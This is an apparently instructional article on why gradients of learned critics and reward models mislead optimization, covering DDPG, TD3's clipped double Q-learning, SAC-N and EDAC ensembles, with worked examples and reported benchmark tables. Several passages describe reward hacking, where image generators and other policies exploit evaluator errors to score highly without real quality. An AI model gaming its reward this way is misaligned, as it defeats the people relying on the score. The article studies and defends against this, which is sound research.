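# Making the gradients of critics and reward models trustworthy: robustness, smoothness and ensembles

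## How a policy is trained through a learned evaluator, and why the gradient can mislead

Many machine-learning systems improve by raising a score that a second neural network computes. An engineer may want a robot that walks far, a picture that people like or a protein that binds well. Measuring these qualities directly is slow or expensive, and rarely shows which small change would help. So the engineer trains a network to predict the measurement, then adjusts the robot's controller, the picture or the protein to raise the prediction. This network is a learned evaluator, and the quantity it predicts is the intended objective.

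Because a learned evaluator is differentiable, software can compute its gradient at any input, which is the direction of small change that raises the score fastest. Following that direction step by step takes far less computation than trying random variations. But the evaluator is an approximation, and its gradient can be badly wrong even when its scores are accurate.

### Evaluators in control, image generation and design

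In robot control, a policy picks an action (such as motor torques) in each state (the robot's joint angles and speeds), and the environment returns a reward. The evaluator is a critic, written Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward of taking action a in state s. Future rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The policy network, called the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

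For image generators, the evaluator is a reward model. A typical one learns from people's choices between two pictures made for the same prompt, then scores any new picture. The intended objective is what people would prefer if asked.

Design problems often need no policy. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the usual recipe for proteins, materials and similar cases. The designer starts with a fixed dataset of designs and their measured properties, fits a network f to the measurements by minimizing the squared error, and then changes the design x itself by repeated small steps:

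$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x f(x_t)$$

where η sets the size of the step. After enough steps x leaves the region that the dataset covers. Nothing has tested f there, and x can keep climbing on the network's mistakes. Kim and colleagues call this objective hacking.

### From the score back to the weights

With a handful of possible actions, a robot could compute the critic's score for each and take the best. Torques are continuous, so finding the best one would take a fresh search in every state. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, replaced the search with a small move uphill. Let μ be a policy with weights θ that maps each state to one action, and let J be its expected total reward. Their theorem states that

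$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^{\mu}(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right]$$

where the average runs over the states that the policy visits. This is the chain rule with two links. The factor on the right is the action gradient, the change in action that would raise Q fastest from where the policy now stands. The factor on the left translates a change in the weights into a change in the action. Take a single joint with the policy a = θs, in state s = 2, and suppose Q rises by 3 per unit of torque. Raising θ by 0.01 raises the torque by 0.02 and the score by about 0.06.

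The update therefore shifts the actor's actions in the direction of the critic's action gradient, as far as the actor's weights allow. The critic's score does not directly enter the update, so adding 1,000 to every value of Q would leave the actor's step unchanged.

The theorem uses the true Q, which is unknown in practice. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* warns that a learned critic substituted for it may not give the true gradient, or even an uphill direction. Silver and colleagues identified a class of critics that are safe to substitute. Among other conditions, the critic's weights must minimize the squared error between its action gradient and the true one. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) extended the method to deep networks in an algorithm called DDPG. Critics of this kind learn from predicted values instead of minimizing that gradient error.

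The same chain reaches into image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, treated the whole procedure as one long differentiable function from weights to picture, and trained the weights to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\left[r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\right]$$

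where c is the prompt, x_T the starting noise and r the reward model. The gradient of r at the finished picture is itself an array shaped like a picture, with one number for each value that could go up or down. Backpropagation carries this array back through the denoising steps and into the weights, just as the action gradient passes into the actor. In practice the chain need not be complete. Clark and colleagues sampled with 50 steps and found that gradients grew explosively when they passed back through many of them, while stopping after the last one gave better results for less computation.

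The main advantage of using the reward's gradient is speed. On a score for aesthetic quality, their method was more than 200 times as fast as an earlier reinforcement-learning approach that did not use the gradient. A recent example of the practice is *Z-Reward* (2026), which describes a generator that learns from the backpropagated gradient of a combined score for prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility.

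In the same experiments, pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. The reward model's gradient doesn't fully explain this collapse, because an objective that averages scores has no term for variety, so even a perfect reward model would permit it. A less ambiguous test used an image classifier's score for "cat" as the reward while prompting the generator for other animals, such as a mouse. The generated animals mostly kept their original shapes but picked up cat-like textures, which was enough to satisfy the classifier. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reward models built to measure aesthetics, human preference or agreement with the prompt. In every setting, training led to unrealistic artifacts that still scored highly.

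### A small error in value, a large error in slope

It's tempting to think that a more accurate evaluator must have a more accurate gradient. A one-line example shows why this fails. Let the intended objective be f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, so that the best choice is x = 1 and the true slope is 1 everywhere. Let the evaluator be

$$\hat f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x)$$

The score is never off by more than 0.01, and its mean squared error is about 0.00005, which most engineers would call an excellent fit. But the derivative of the error is 10 cos(1000x), so the slope can be off by as much as 10, which is ten times the true slope. The evaluator's slope therefore swings between −9 and 11. It is negative on about 47% of the line, where the gradient points away from the better choice. Gradient ascent with very small steps stops at the nearest crest of the ripple, and the crests are only 0.0063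 apart, so it barely moves.

A ripple of height ε and frequency ω adds at most ε to the value error but up to εω to the slope error. Because ω can be arbitrarily large, a bound on the value error alone does not bound the slope error.

If the score is within 0.01 of the truth everywhere, the x with the highest score is at most 0.02 worse than the true best. Ripples therefore make the gradient's direction unreliable but barely affect a direct comparison of options. Real evaluators have no such guarantee, because their errors are small on inputs like the training data but can be any size elsewhere. A policy that follows gradients can therefore go wrong in two ways, by following ripples near the data or by following a broad, smooth error far from it.

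Two standard terms describe the ripples. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

for all pairs of inputs, in other words the steepest rate of change that the function allows. In the example it is 1 for the intended objective and 11 for the evaluator. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, no longer than some fixed radius, that causes a large and unwarranted change in a network's output. The classic case is a change too slight to notice that makes a classifier name the wrong object. For an evaluator, the equivalent is a slight change that raises the score and does little or nothing for the intended objective. Moving from a trough of the ripple to the next crest, a distance of 0.003, raises the score by 0.023 and the true objective by only 0.003. An image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and an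 invisible shift in each of them can add up to a large jump in score. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking in image generators to an adversarial attack for this reason, with the generator's training in the attacker's place.

### What training on values leaves open

A reward model or design surrogate learns from scores or comparisons at particular inputs. A critic usually learns by shrinking its temporal-difference error:

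$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s')) - Q(s,a)$$

The temporal-difference error is the gap between the critic's prediction at one step and the reward just received plus the discounted prediction at the next. It is computed only from values, and doesn't compare Q(s, a) with Q at a slightly different action in the same state. A robot with continuous joint angles rarely returns to exactly the same state, so its data rarely include two different actions from one state either. Between data points, the critic's output depends on how the network happens to interpolate.

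Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, pointed out early that temporal-difference methods do not directly estimate the gradient that the actor needs. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, put the point as an inequality. The error in the policy gradient is at most

$$\frac{L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left\|\nabla_a\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\big)\right\|$$

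with the gradient taken at the policy's own action. Here $\hat Q$ is the learned critic and $L_\pi$ limits how strongly the policy's actions respond to its weights. The value error does not appear, only its gradient, and at γ = 0.99 the factor in front multiplies that gradient by 100. This is an upper limit, so a critic with a poor action gradient may do less damage than the formula permits. Both pairs of researchers went on to train the gradient itself.

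Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, demonstrated the problem in a very simple setting. There is one state, and the action is a single number between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action falls in a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They trained a critic with DDPG and plotted its score and the size of its action gradient across the whole range. The score varied irregularly from one action to the next, which made the gradient noisy and unstable.

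This is a deliberately hard case. A step-shaped reward has zero gradient almost everywhere, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains, so there is no true slope to recover. To help the actor, the critic would have to rise toward 0.5 from both sides, and the temporal-difference loss does not require that. Na and Lee also show the result only in a figure and don't report how often the gradient pointed the wrong way. The experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary tasks.

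In larger tests, they compared DDPG with a variant that scores randomly shifted actions instead of differentiating the critic, using seven simulated walking and balancing tasks with five runs each. When rewards were divided into discrete steps, the variant had the higher average on six tasks, although some margins were well within the variation between runs. With the usual smooth rewards, plain DDPG had the higher average on five of the seven, and on the humanoid task it scored about 2,496 against the variant's 438. So a critic trained only on values often has a usable gradient when the reward is smooth. This is because networks tend to interpolate smoothly; the training objective does not ensure it.

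### Text models learn from the score

Language models mostly avoid this particular danger. A text is a sequence of discrete tokens, and there is no infinitesimal step from one word to another along which to follow a gradient. In the standard setup, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays out, the action is a whole sampled answer and the reward model gives it one number. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable, by way of

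$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

for a prompt x and an answer y. Here r is only a multiplier, and nobody differentiates it with respect to the text. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) lists the common algorithms of this family as PPO, RLOO and GRPO.

Best-of-n selection is simpler still and does not change the model's weights. It draws n answers from the model and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Increasing n optimizes the evaluator's score more strongly.

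To say how far training has moved a model, researchers use the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the trained model from the original is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers the original would rarely have given. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward. This penalty keeps answers plausible by the original model's standards and so limits overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall.

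Experiments on text models test whether a policy can exploit a reward model's scores, but they don't test the reward model's input gradient, because the training never uses it. As the ripple calculation shows, choosing among sampled answers can do serious harm only if some answers have large errors in value. A method that succeeds on text has dealt with these large errors, but may have done nothing about steepness. Results from robot control, design and backpropagated image rewards provide direct evidence about the gradient, though wrong scores can mislead there too.

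Hardening is any change to an evaluator, or to the use of its score, that aims to make its errors harder to exploit. With a real evaluator, as in the ripple example, it matters whether the change affects where the climb leads or only how fast it gets there. Dividing the rippled evaluator by 11 lowers its Lipschitz constant to 1 but leaves every crest in place, so a climber with small steps reaches the same crest more slowly. Averaging the score over random shifts of about 0.005 shrinks the ripple more than 100,000-fold and keeps the true slope of 1, so the climb heads for x = 1. If the error is instead a broad tilt of −2x, the same averaging leaves it intact, and the climb goes steadily to the wrong end.

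## Taking the lower of two critics and smoothing their targets

A critic learns partly from its own predictions, so an error at one state can spread to the states that lead there. Overestimates spread most easily, because the policy is trained to choose actions that the critic scores highly. Researchers call the result overestimation bias. The standard remedy in robot control is to train two critics and learn from the lower of their predictions. This corrects the critics' values well, but it affects the gradient used to train the policy less directly.

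### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a robot has ten available actions, each truly worth 0, and a critic scores each one with an independent random error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic is unbiased on any action chosen in advance, but the highest of the ten scores averages about 1.54 because it belongs to whichever action has the highest error.

Temporal-difference learning passes this error back to earlier steps through bootstrapping, in which the critic's target for one step includes its own prediction for the next. If the prediction for the next step is 1.54 too high, the critic learns a value about 1.5 too high for the current step, and the value it learns for the step before contains that error plus a new one. If the same overestimate b recurs at every step, the total bias settles at γb/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 99b, or roughly 150 when b = 1.54, although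 the true value of every action is zero.

In continuous control the actor takes no maximum, only small steps up the critic's gradient. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, argued that this is enough to cause the same bias. Starting from one policy, they compared two small updates of equal length. One follows the gradient of the learned critic $\hat Q$ and gives the policy $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the gradient of the true value Q and gives $\pi_{\text{true}}$. For small enough steps, each update is the best one by the standard of its own function. If the critic also does not underrate $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average, three inequalities form a chain:

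$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Q(s,\pi_{\text{approx}})] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat Q(s,\pi_{\text{true}})] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q(s,\pi_{\text{true}})] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q(s,\pi_{\text{approx}})]$$

The two ends of the chain show that the critic overrates the policy the actor actually adopts.

For example, suppose an action has two components, and the true value and the critic's estimate are both 0 at the current action, with gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively. A step of length 0.1 along the true gradient raises both by 0.1, so the critic has no bias there. A step of the same length along the critic's gradient raises its estimate by 0.141 but the true value by only 0.071. The critic now overestimates the value by a factor of two, purely because its gradient is in the wrong direction, and bootstrapping can spread this error.

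The middle inequality is an assumption that can fail. A critic with gradient (0.5, 0) points the right way but underestimates the gain, predicting 0.05 when the true gain is 0.1. The argument also covers only a single small step and does not quantify the bias. When the updates differ in length, Fujimoto and colleagues need a stronger condition: the critic must be correct on average for all policies on a stretch of the path toward $\pi_{\text{true}}$.

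To see whether the bias arises in practice, they trained DDPG on two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the discounted rewards the current policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were clearly too high on both tasks, although the paper shows the gap only as curves.

### From double Q-learning to the minimum

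An older remedy, double Q-learning, separates choosing an action from valuing it. In the ten-action example, one critic would pick the action and an independent critic would score it. The second critic's errors don't affect the choice, so its score for the chosen action averages 0, the correct value.

Fujimoto and colleagues tried two versions of this in continuous control. Double DQN uses a slowly updated copy of the critic for the second estimate. Because the policy also changes slowly, the copy was too similar to the original, and overestimation stayed about as bad as in DDPG. Full double Q-learning trains two actors and two critics, and each critic's targets come from the other critic. This helped more but left some overestimation. The critics were not independent, because they learned from each other and from the same buffer of past experience. In some states, the critic meant to correct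 the other gave an even higher estimate.

Clipped double Q-learning caps the score from the critic that the actor is trained to maximize by using the lower of the two critics' values in the target. With independent critics in the ten-action example, the minimum averages about −0.05, compared with 1.54 for a single critic. On Hopper and Walker2d, the method greatly reduced the measured overestimation.

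### TD3 step by step

The full algorithm is called TD3, for Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient. It adds the minimum and two further changes to DDPG. Besides one actor and two critics, it keeps a target network for each, which is a copy that moves slowly toward the current version so that the training targets don't jump around. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The robot takes the actor's action plus a little exploration noise, and a buffer stores the state, action, reward and next state.
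2. The algorithm draws 100 stored transitions. For each next state s′, the target actor proposes an action, and the algorithm adds random noise ε with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at ±0.5.
3. Both target critics score this noisy action, and the lower score goes into the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} \hat Q'_i\big(s',\, \mu'(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

4. Both critics take a training step toward the same y.
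5. In every second round, the actor takes a step up the action gradient of critic 1, and each target network moves 0.5% of the way toward its current version.

Adding noise to the action in step 2 is called target policy smoothing. A deterministic actor can settle on a narrow peak in the critic, and without noise the target would include the peak's full height. Suppose the action is a single number and the peak is 10 units high and 0.05 wide. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the noisy action lands on the peak only about 10% of the time, so the peak adds about 1 to the average target instead of 10. The cutoff keeps the noisy action close to the actor's own action.

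This smoothing acts on the label for the previous state. Unlike Na and Lee's smoothed critic, it does not average the function that the actor differentiates, so ripples between actions in the current state can remain. Smoother labels may still encourage a smoother critic, as Fujimoto and colleagues intended, but they did not measure the critic's action gradient.

Step 5 delays the actor's updates because of an experiment on Hopper. With a fixed policy, the critic's values stabilized whether its target network was updated quickly or slowly. When the policy was learning too, fast target updates made the values diverge. Each critic update leaves some temporal-difference error, and these errors accumulate along a trajectory. If the actor updates before they shrink, its policy can shift toward actions with inaccurate values. Waiting longer than two rounds should reduce the error further, but the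 actor would get too little training in the same number of steps.

### What each part contributed

Fujimoto and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time. They also tested a retuned version of DDPG with only the minimum of two critics added. The scores below are average returns near the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps each, rounded to whole numbers.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
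|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Double Q-learning in place of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
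| Double DQN in place of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Taking the minimum of the two critics matters most on Ant, a four-legged robot, where removing it from TD3 lowers the return by 80% and adding it to DDPG gives most of TD3's improvement over DDPG. Of the three remedies, those that reduce overestimation more also rank higher on Ant. On Hopper, the minimum helps little by itself, and removing any one part of TD3 lowers its return by more than a quarter.

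HalfCheetah doesn't fit the pattern. Adding the minimum to DDPG lowered the return by 23%, and Double DQN scored best, although it had reduced overestimation least in the earlier measurements. The table doesn't show the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, inflated values evidently did not stop the actor from finding a fast gait, which is possible because an overestimate equal for all actions in a state leaves the action gradient unchanged.

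### The actor still climbs one critic

For the same reason, there is a limit to what taking the minimum can fix. TD3 uses the minimum to compute the target in step 3, but it updates the actor in step 5 using critic 1 alone. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a single actor on critic 1 to save computation, and their ablations do not include an actor trained to maximize the minimum.

Consider a robot that can respond to a gap in the floor in three ways:

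| Action | True value | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short step | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Long step | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Jump | 5 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

Critic 1 badly overrates the jump, so an actor trained on critic 1 learns to jump. The target for the preceding state then uses the lower of the two critics' values for jumping, which is 6. This is close to the true value of 5, whereas critic 1 alone would have given 14. But the robot still jumps, and earns 5 points less than it would with the short step.

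The actor does benefit indirectly, because in earlier states, actions that lead to the gap no longer look as if they will earn 14. At the gap itself, the correction has to come from experience. The robot jumps, the buffer records the result, and further training lowers critic 1's score for the jump toward 5. A robot learning from a fixed dataset with no jumps would not get this correction.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a related algorithm whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions and earns a bonus for keeping it random. According to *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024), SAC usually uses the minimum for the actor's update as well as the critic's target. Without the bonus, an SAC actor at the gap would compare 9, 8 and 6 and favour the short step. The minimum corrects the choice here because critic 2 does not share the error. If critic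 2 had scored the jump at 13, both algorithms would still jump.

Even in SAC, the minimum does not make the gradient more accurate. At any action, the gradient of the minimum is the gradient of whichever critic is lower there, and that critic may have the better value but the worse slope. If both critics carry the ripple from the earlier one-line example, shifted sideways relative to each other, their minimum still has slopes between −9 and 11. The minimum can, however, remove a high peak that appears in only one critic.

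Taking the lower critic also indirectly makes the targets favour actions that lead to states where the estimates are reliable. When both critics are noisy but unbiased, the lower one tends to fall further below the true value as the noise grows. If their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, it is too low by 0.56σ on average. Fujimoto and colleagues count this preference for reliable estimates as a secondary benefit, but it is the main benefit in methods with larger ensembles.

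### The cost of underestimating

That shortfall is also the main objection to the minimum. The near-perfect −0.05 in the ten-action example depended on the actor fully exploiting critic 1's errors. If the actor has not exploited them, neither critic is too high on average and the minimum is 0.56σ too low. Bootstrapping can compound this bias just as it compounds overestimation. Gao, Chao and colleagues (2021) write in *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning* that the minimum decreases the likelihood of overestimation "by increasing the likelihood of underestimation". They keep the minimum but also try to reduce the critic's error itself, by penalizing the KL divergence between each policy and the previous one.

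Fujimoto and colleagues reply that overestimates spread more than underestimates. The actor moves toward overrated actions, so their inflated values enter later targets, but it moves away from underrated actions, so their low values mostly do not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this reason for taking the minimum in SAC, noting that underestimation may slow improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor toward actions that only seem valuable.

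They also prove that the bias disappears and clipped double Q-learning converges to the optimal values when there are finitely many states and actions, the values are stored in a table, and data is unlimited. Both tables move toward the same target, so every update shrinks the difference between them, and taking the minimum has no effect once they are equal. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. Two networks can also converge to the same wrong value, in which case taking the minimum doesn't correct the error.

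The case for pessimism is weaker when a robot can gather new data. Trying an overrated action exposes the error, but the robot may never try a good action that the critics underrate, so that error can persist. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of learning from fixed datasets, says pessimism is often necessary when the data cover only some of the possible actions, but questions whether an algorithm that can collect more data needs it. One compromise is to adjust the degree of pessimism during training. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) credits this method to Moskovitz and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 to correct TD3's underestimation.

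### Whether well-regularized critics still need the minimum

Taking the minimum still improved performance in some recent experiments. *ADDQ* (2025) compared ways of computing the target for critics that predict a whole distribution of possible returns. On simulated robots, a single critic and ordinary double Q-learning, even with that paper's own improvements, both performed far worse than clipped double Q-learning. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) removed the minimum from a distributional critic on three locomotion tasks, and performance clearly dropped.

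Taking the lower of two critics can hurt performance when the critics are large and heavily regularized. Nauman and colleagues built an algorithm called BRO on top of SAC, with a critic about seven times the usual size. To keep it from fitting extreme values, they used layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, weight decay, which shrinks its weights, and periodic resets, which restart it from scratch. BRO averages the two critics instead of taking the minimum, both when computing the target and when training the actor. In a comparison on ten tasks with ten runs each, putting the minimum back was among the most damaging changes they tried, along with shrinking the critic and training it less often. They show how much performance dropped only in a chart.

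Their measurements on four simulated dog tasks suggest what had replaced the minimum. All three networks below used BRO's average of two critics.

| Critic network | Final return | Average predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's own, with layer normalization | 763.5 | 58 |
| An earlier design with spectral normalization | 73.5 | 154 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 |

An episode on these tasks returns at most about 1,000, so the plain network's values are far too high. BRO's network kept its values from exploding without taking a minimum. The spectrally normalized network also avoided the explosion, but it earned less than half the return of the plain one, so keeping values at a sensible size was not enough to produce a good policy. Nauman and colleagues warn against looking for a single cause of failure on these tasks. Their comparisons of returns also don't show whether averaging gives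 the actor a better gradient or simply lets it explore more boldly.

Later designs use the minimum selectively. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) combined SAC with another heavily normalized network and kept the minimum only for HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid robot tasks. Its successor, SimbaV2, presented in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), switched the minimum off for 38 of 57 tasks and raised the best average score from 0.780 to 0.892. This shows that a regularized critic can do very well without the minimum, but not that the minimum would have hurt, because none of the thirteen design changes tested in the paper was to switch it on or off.

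SimbaV2 keeps the minimum of the two critics on tasks where an episode can end early in failure, such as when a robot falls. This is probably because the robot gets no more reward after a fall, so one overrated action does far more damage. The TD3 results only partly support this rule. Removing the minimum did no harm on HalfCheetah but hurt performance most on Ant, even though Fujimoto and colleagues class both as tasks with episodes of stable length.

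## Penalizing disagreement among many critics

Taking the lower of two critics' scores reduces the score most where the critics disagree most. Penalizing disagreement is a side effect of this method, but it becomes the main purpose when there are tens or hundreds of critics. Disagreement is measured by the spread of the critics' scores for the same action, and it serves as an estimate of how poorly the data determine that action's value.

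The critics in an ensemble usually have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights. Training pulls them toward the same values on recorded actions. On other actions, each network's score depends on how it happens to interpolate, so the scores differ. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

It matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where a robot learns from a fixed dataset and can't try an overrated action to expose the error. A common remedy is to train on a lower confidence bound:

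$$m(s,a) - \kappa\,\sigma(s,a)$$

Here m is the critics' average score, σ is the standard deviation of their scores, and κ sets the degree of pessimism. An action needs a good average score and little disagreement among the critics to rank highly.

### Why the minimum acts as a penalty

Taking the minimum of N critics has nearly the same effect. Suppose their scores for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Each score is then m + σz, where z is a standard normal draw, so the lowest score falls below m on average by σ times a constant that depends only on N.

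To estimate the constant, note that N random draws split a distribution into N + 1 parts of equal average probability. The lowest draw therefore lies near the point with probability 1/(N + 1) below it. A small correction for the shape of the normal curve gives the approximation that An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, took from earlier work in statistics:

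$$\text{average minimum} \approx m - c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{8N-\pi}{8N+8-2\pi}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution.

| Number of critics | Standard deviations subtracted |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.03 |

The exact figure for two critics is 0.56, so the approximation is already close. The penalty grows slowly with the number of critics. Going from 10 to 500 only doubles it, and a penalty of 4 standard deviations would take about 19,000. Subtracting κσ directly gives a strong penalty with far fewer critics.

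The two versions also give the actor different gradients. The minimum still passes on only the lowest critic's gradient, as it does with two critics. For the lower confidence bound, differentiating m − κσ gives a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(1-\kappa\,\frac{Q_j-m}{\sigma}\right)\nabla_a Q_j$$

With κ = 4, any critic that scores the action more than a quarter of a standard deviation above the critics' average gets a negative weight, which pushes the actor toward actions that critic scores lower. In both cases, the direction of the actor's update still comes entirely from the critics' learned gradients.

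### SAC with hundreds of critics

An and colleagues increased the number of critics in SAC from 2 to N and called the result SAC-N. As in ordinary SAC, the minimum enters both the critics' target and the actor's objective. Leaving out the bonus for randomness, these are

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j} Q'_j(s',a') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\min_{j} Q_j(s,a)\Big]$$

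The experiments use D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets that includes data from simulated walking robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert trained with live access to the simulator. The "medium" datasets come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and the "replay" datasets contain everything a policy did while it was learning. The table gives the average over 18 datasets and the result for one of the hardest, with four runs each. EDAC is the paper's second method, a modification of SAC-N.

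| Method | Average of 18 datasets | Hopper, medium |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the data | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| SAC with two critics | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 61.9 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 100.3 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 101.6 |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the strongest earlier method, lowers the scores of actions outside the data, whether or not critics disagree about them.

Measurements on a HalfCheetah dataset support the disagreement explanation. With ten critics, the standard deviation of their estimates and the gap between their average and minimum estimates were larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training. Adding critics widened this difference.

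SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on the Hopper tasks, but at most 20 on nearly all the others. A later comparison suggests that it is also fragile on Hopper. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) quotes benchmark scores on hopper-medium of 40.8 for SAC-N and 101.7 for EDAC. Across nine datasets, the quoted scores average 83.5 for SAC-N and 92.9 for EDAC, while the scores An and colleagues reported on the same datasets average 92.7 and 93.5. Hopper-medium accounts for most of the gap between SAC-N's two averages.

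### Critics that slope the same way

An and colleagues looked for the reason in the critics' action gradients. On hopper-medium, they measured the lowest cosine similarity between any two critics' gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The policy did worse when the gradients were more closely aligned. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a larger ensemble has more pairs of critics, which tends to reduce the lowest similarity.

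There is also a mathematical reason to expect the link. Start at a recorded action a, where training has brought all the critics to about the same value Q(s, a), and move a small distance k in the direction of a unit vector w. To a first approximation, critic j now gives

$$Q_j(s,a+kw) \approx Q(s,a) + k\,w^{\mathsf T}\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)$$

The first term is the same for every critic, so only the second adds to the variance of their scores:

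$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\,w$$

The matrix in the middle is the covariance of the gradients across the ensemble, so near the data, critics disagree about a move only to the extent that their slopes along it differ.

Suppose an action has two components and two critics have gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). A unit step along the second component raises one score by 0.6 and lowers the other by 0.6, so the minimum of the two falls. A unit step along the first component raises both scores by 0.8. Because the critics agree on this step, the actor takes it without penalty, even if it lowers the true value.

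An and colleagues also prove a general limit for gradients scaled to length 1. If every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, then in some direction the variance is at most

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\varepsilon$$

where d is the number of action components. This follows because the gradients' total variance over d perpendicular directions is at most ε(N − 1)/N, and the smallest share can't exceed the average. With 50 critics, three motors and a lowest similarity of 0.98, the standard deviation in the weakest direction is at most 0.08k. Adding critics with equally similar gradients barely changes this limit, so the ensemble has to rely on the slowly growing multiple of σ.

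EDAC, short for ensemble-diversified actor-critic, instead pushes the gradients apart. It adds a penalty to the critics' loss, computed at recorded actions:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)$$

Reducing this sum shortens the average of the unit gradients, which raises their total variance. Targeting the direction with the least variance would address the problem more exactly, but An and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation. With the penalty, fewer than 50 critics were enough on the Hopper tasks. A thousand training steps took 31 seconds and used 1.8 GB of memory, compared with 44 seconds and 5.1 GB for SAC with 500 critics.

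Pushing the critics' values apart works less well than EDAC, because the critics should agree on recorded actions. On expert data for Walker2d, the best of three versions that did this earned a return of 511, while EDAC earned 5,236. In the version with the strongest push, the standard deviation of the critics' values was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, so it penalized recorded actions heavily too. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5.

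### When the critics agree because they are right

Critics' gradients can also agree because the data contain evidence about which direction is better. EDAC penalizes this agreement in the same way as agreement that arises by chance from how the critics interpolate.

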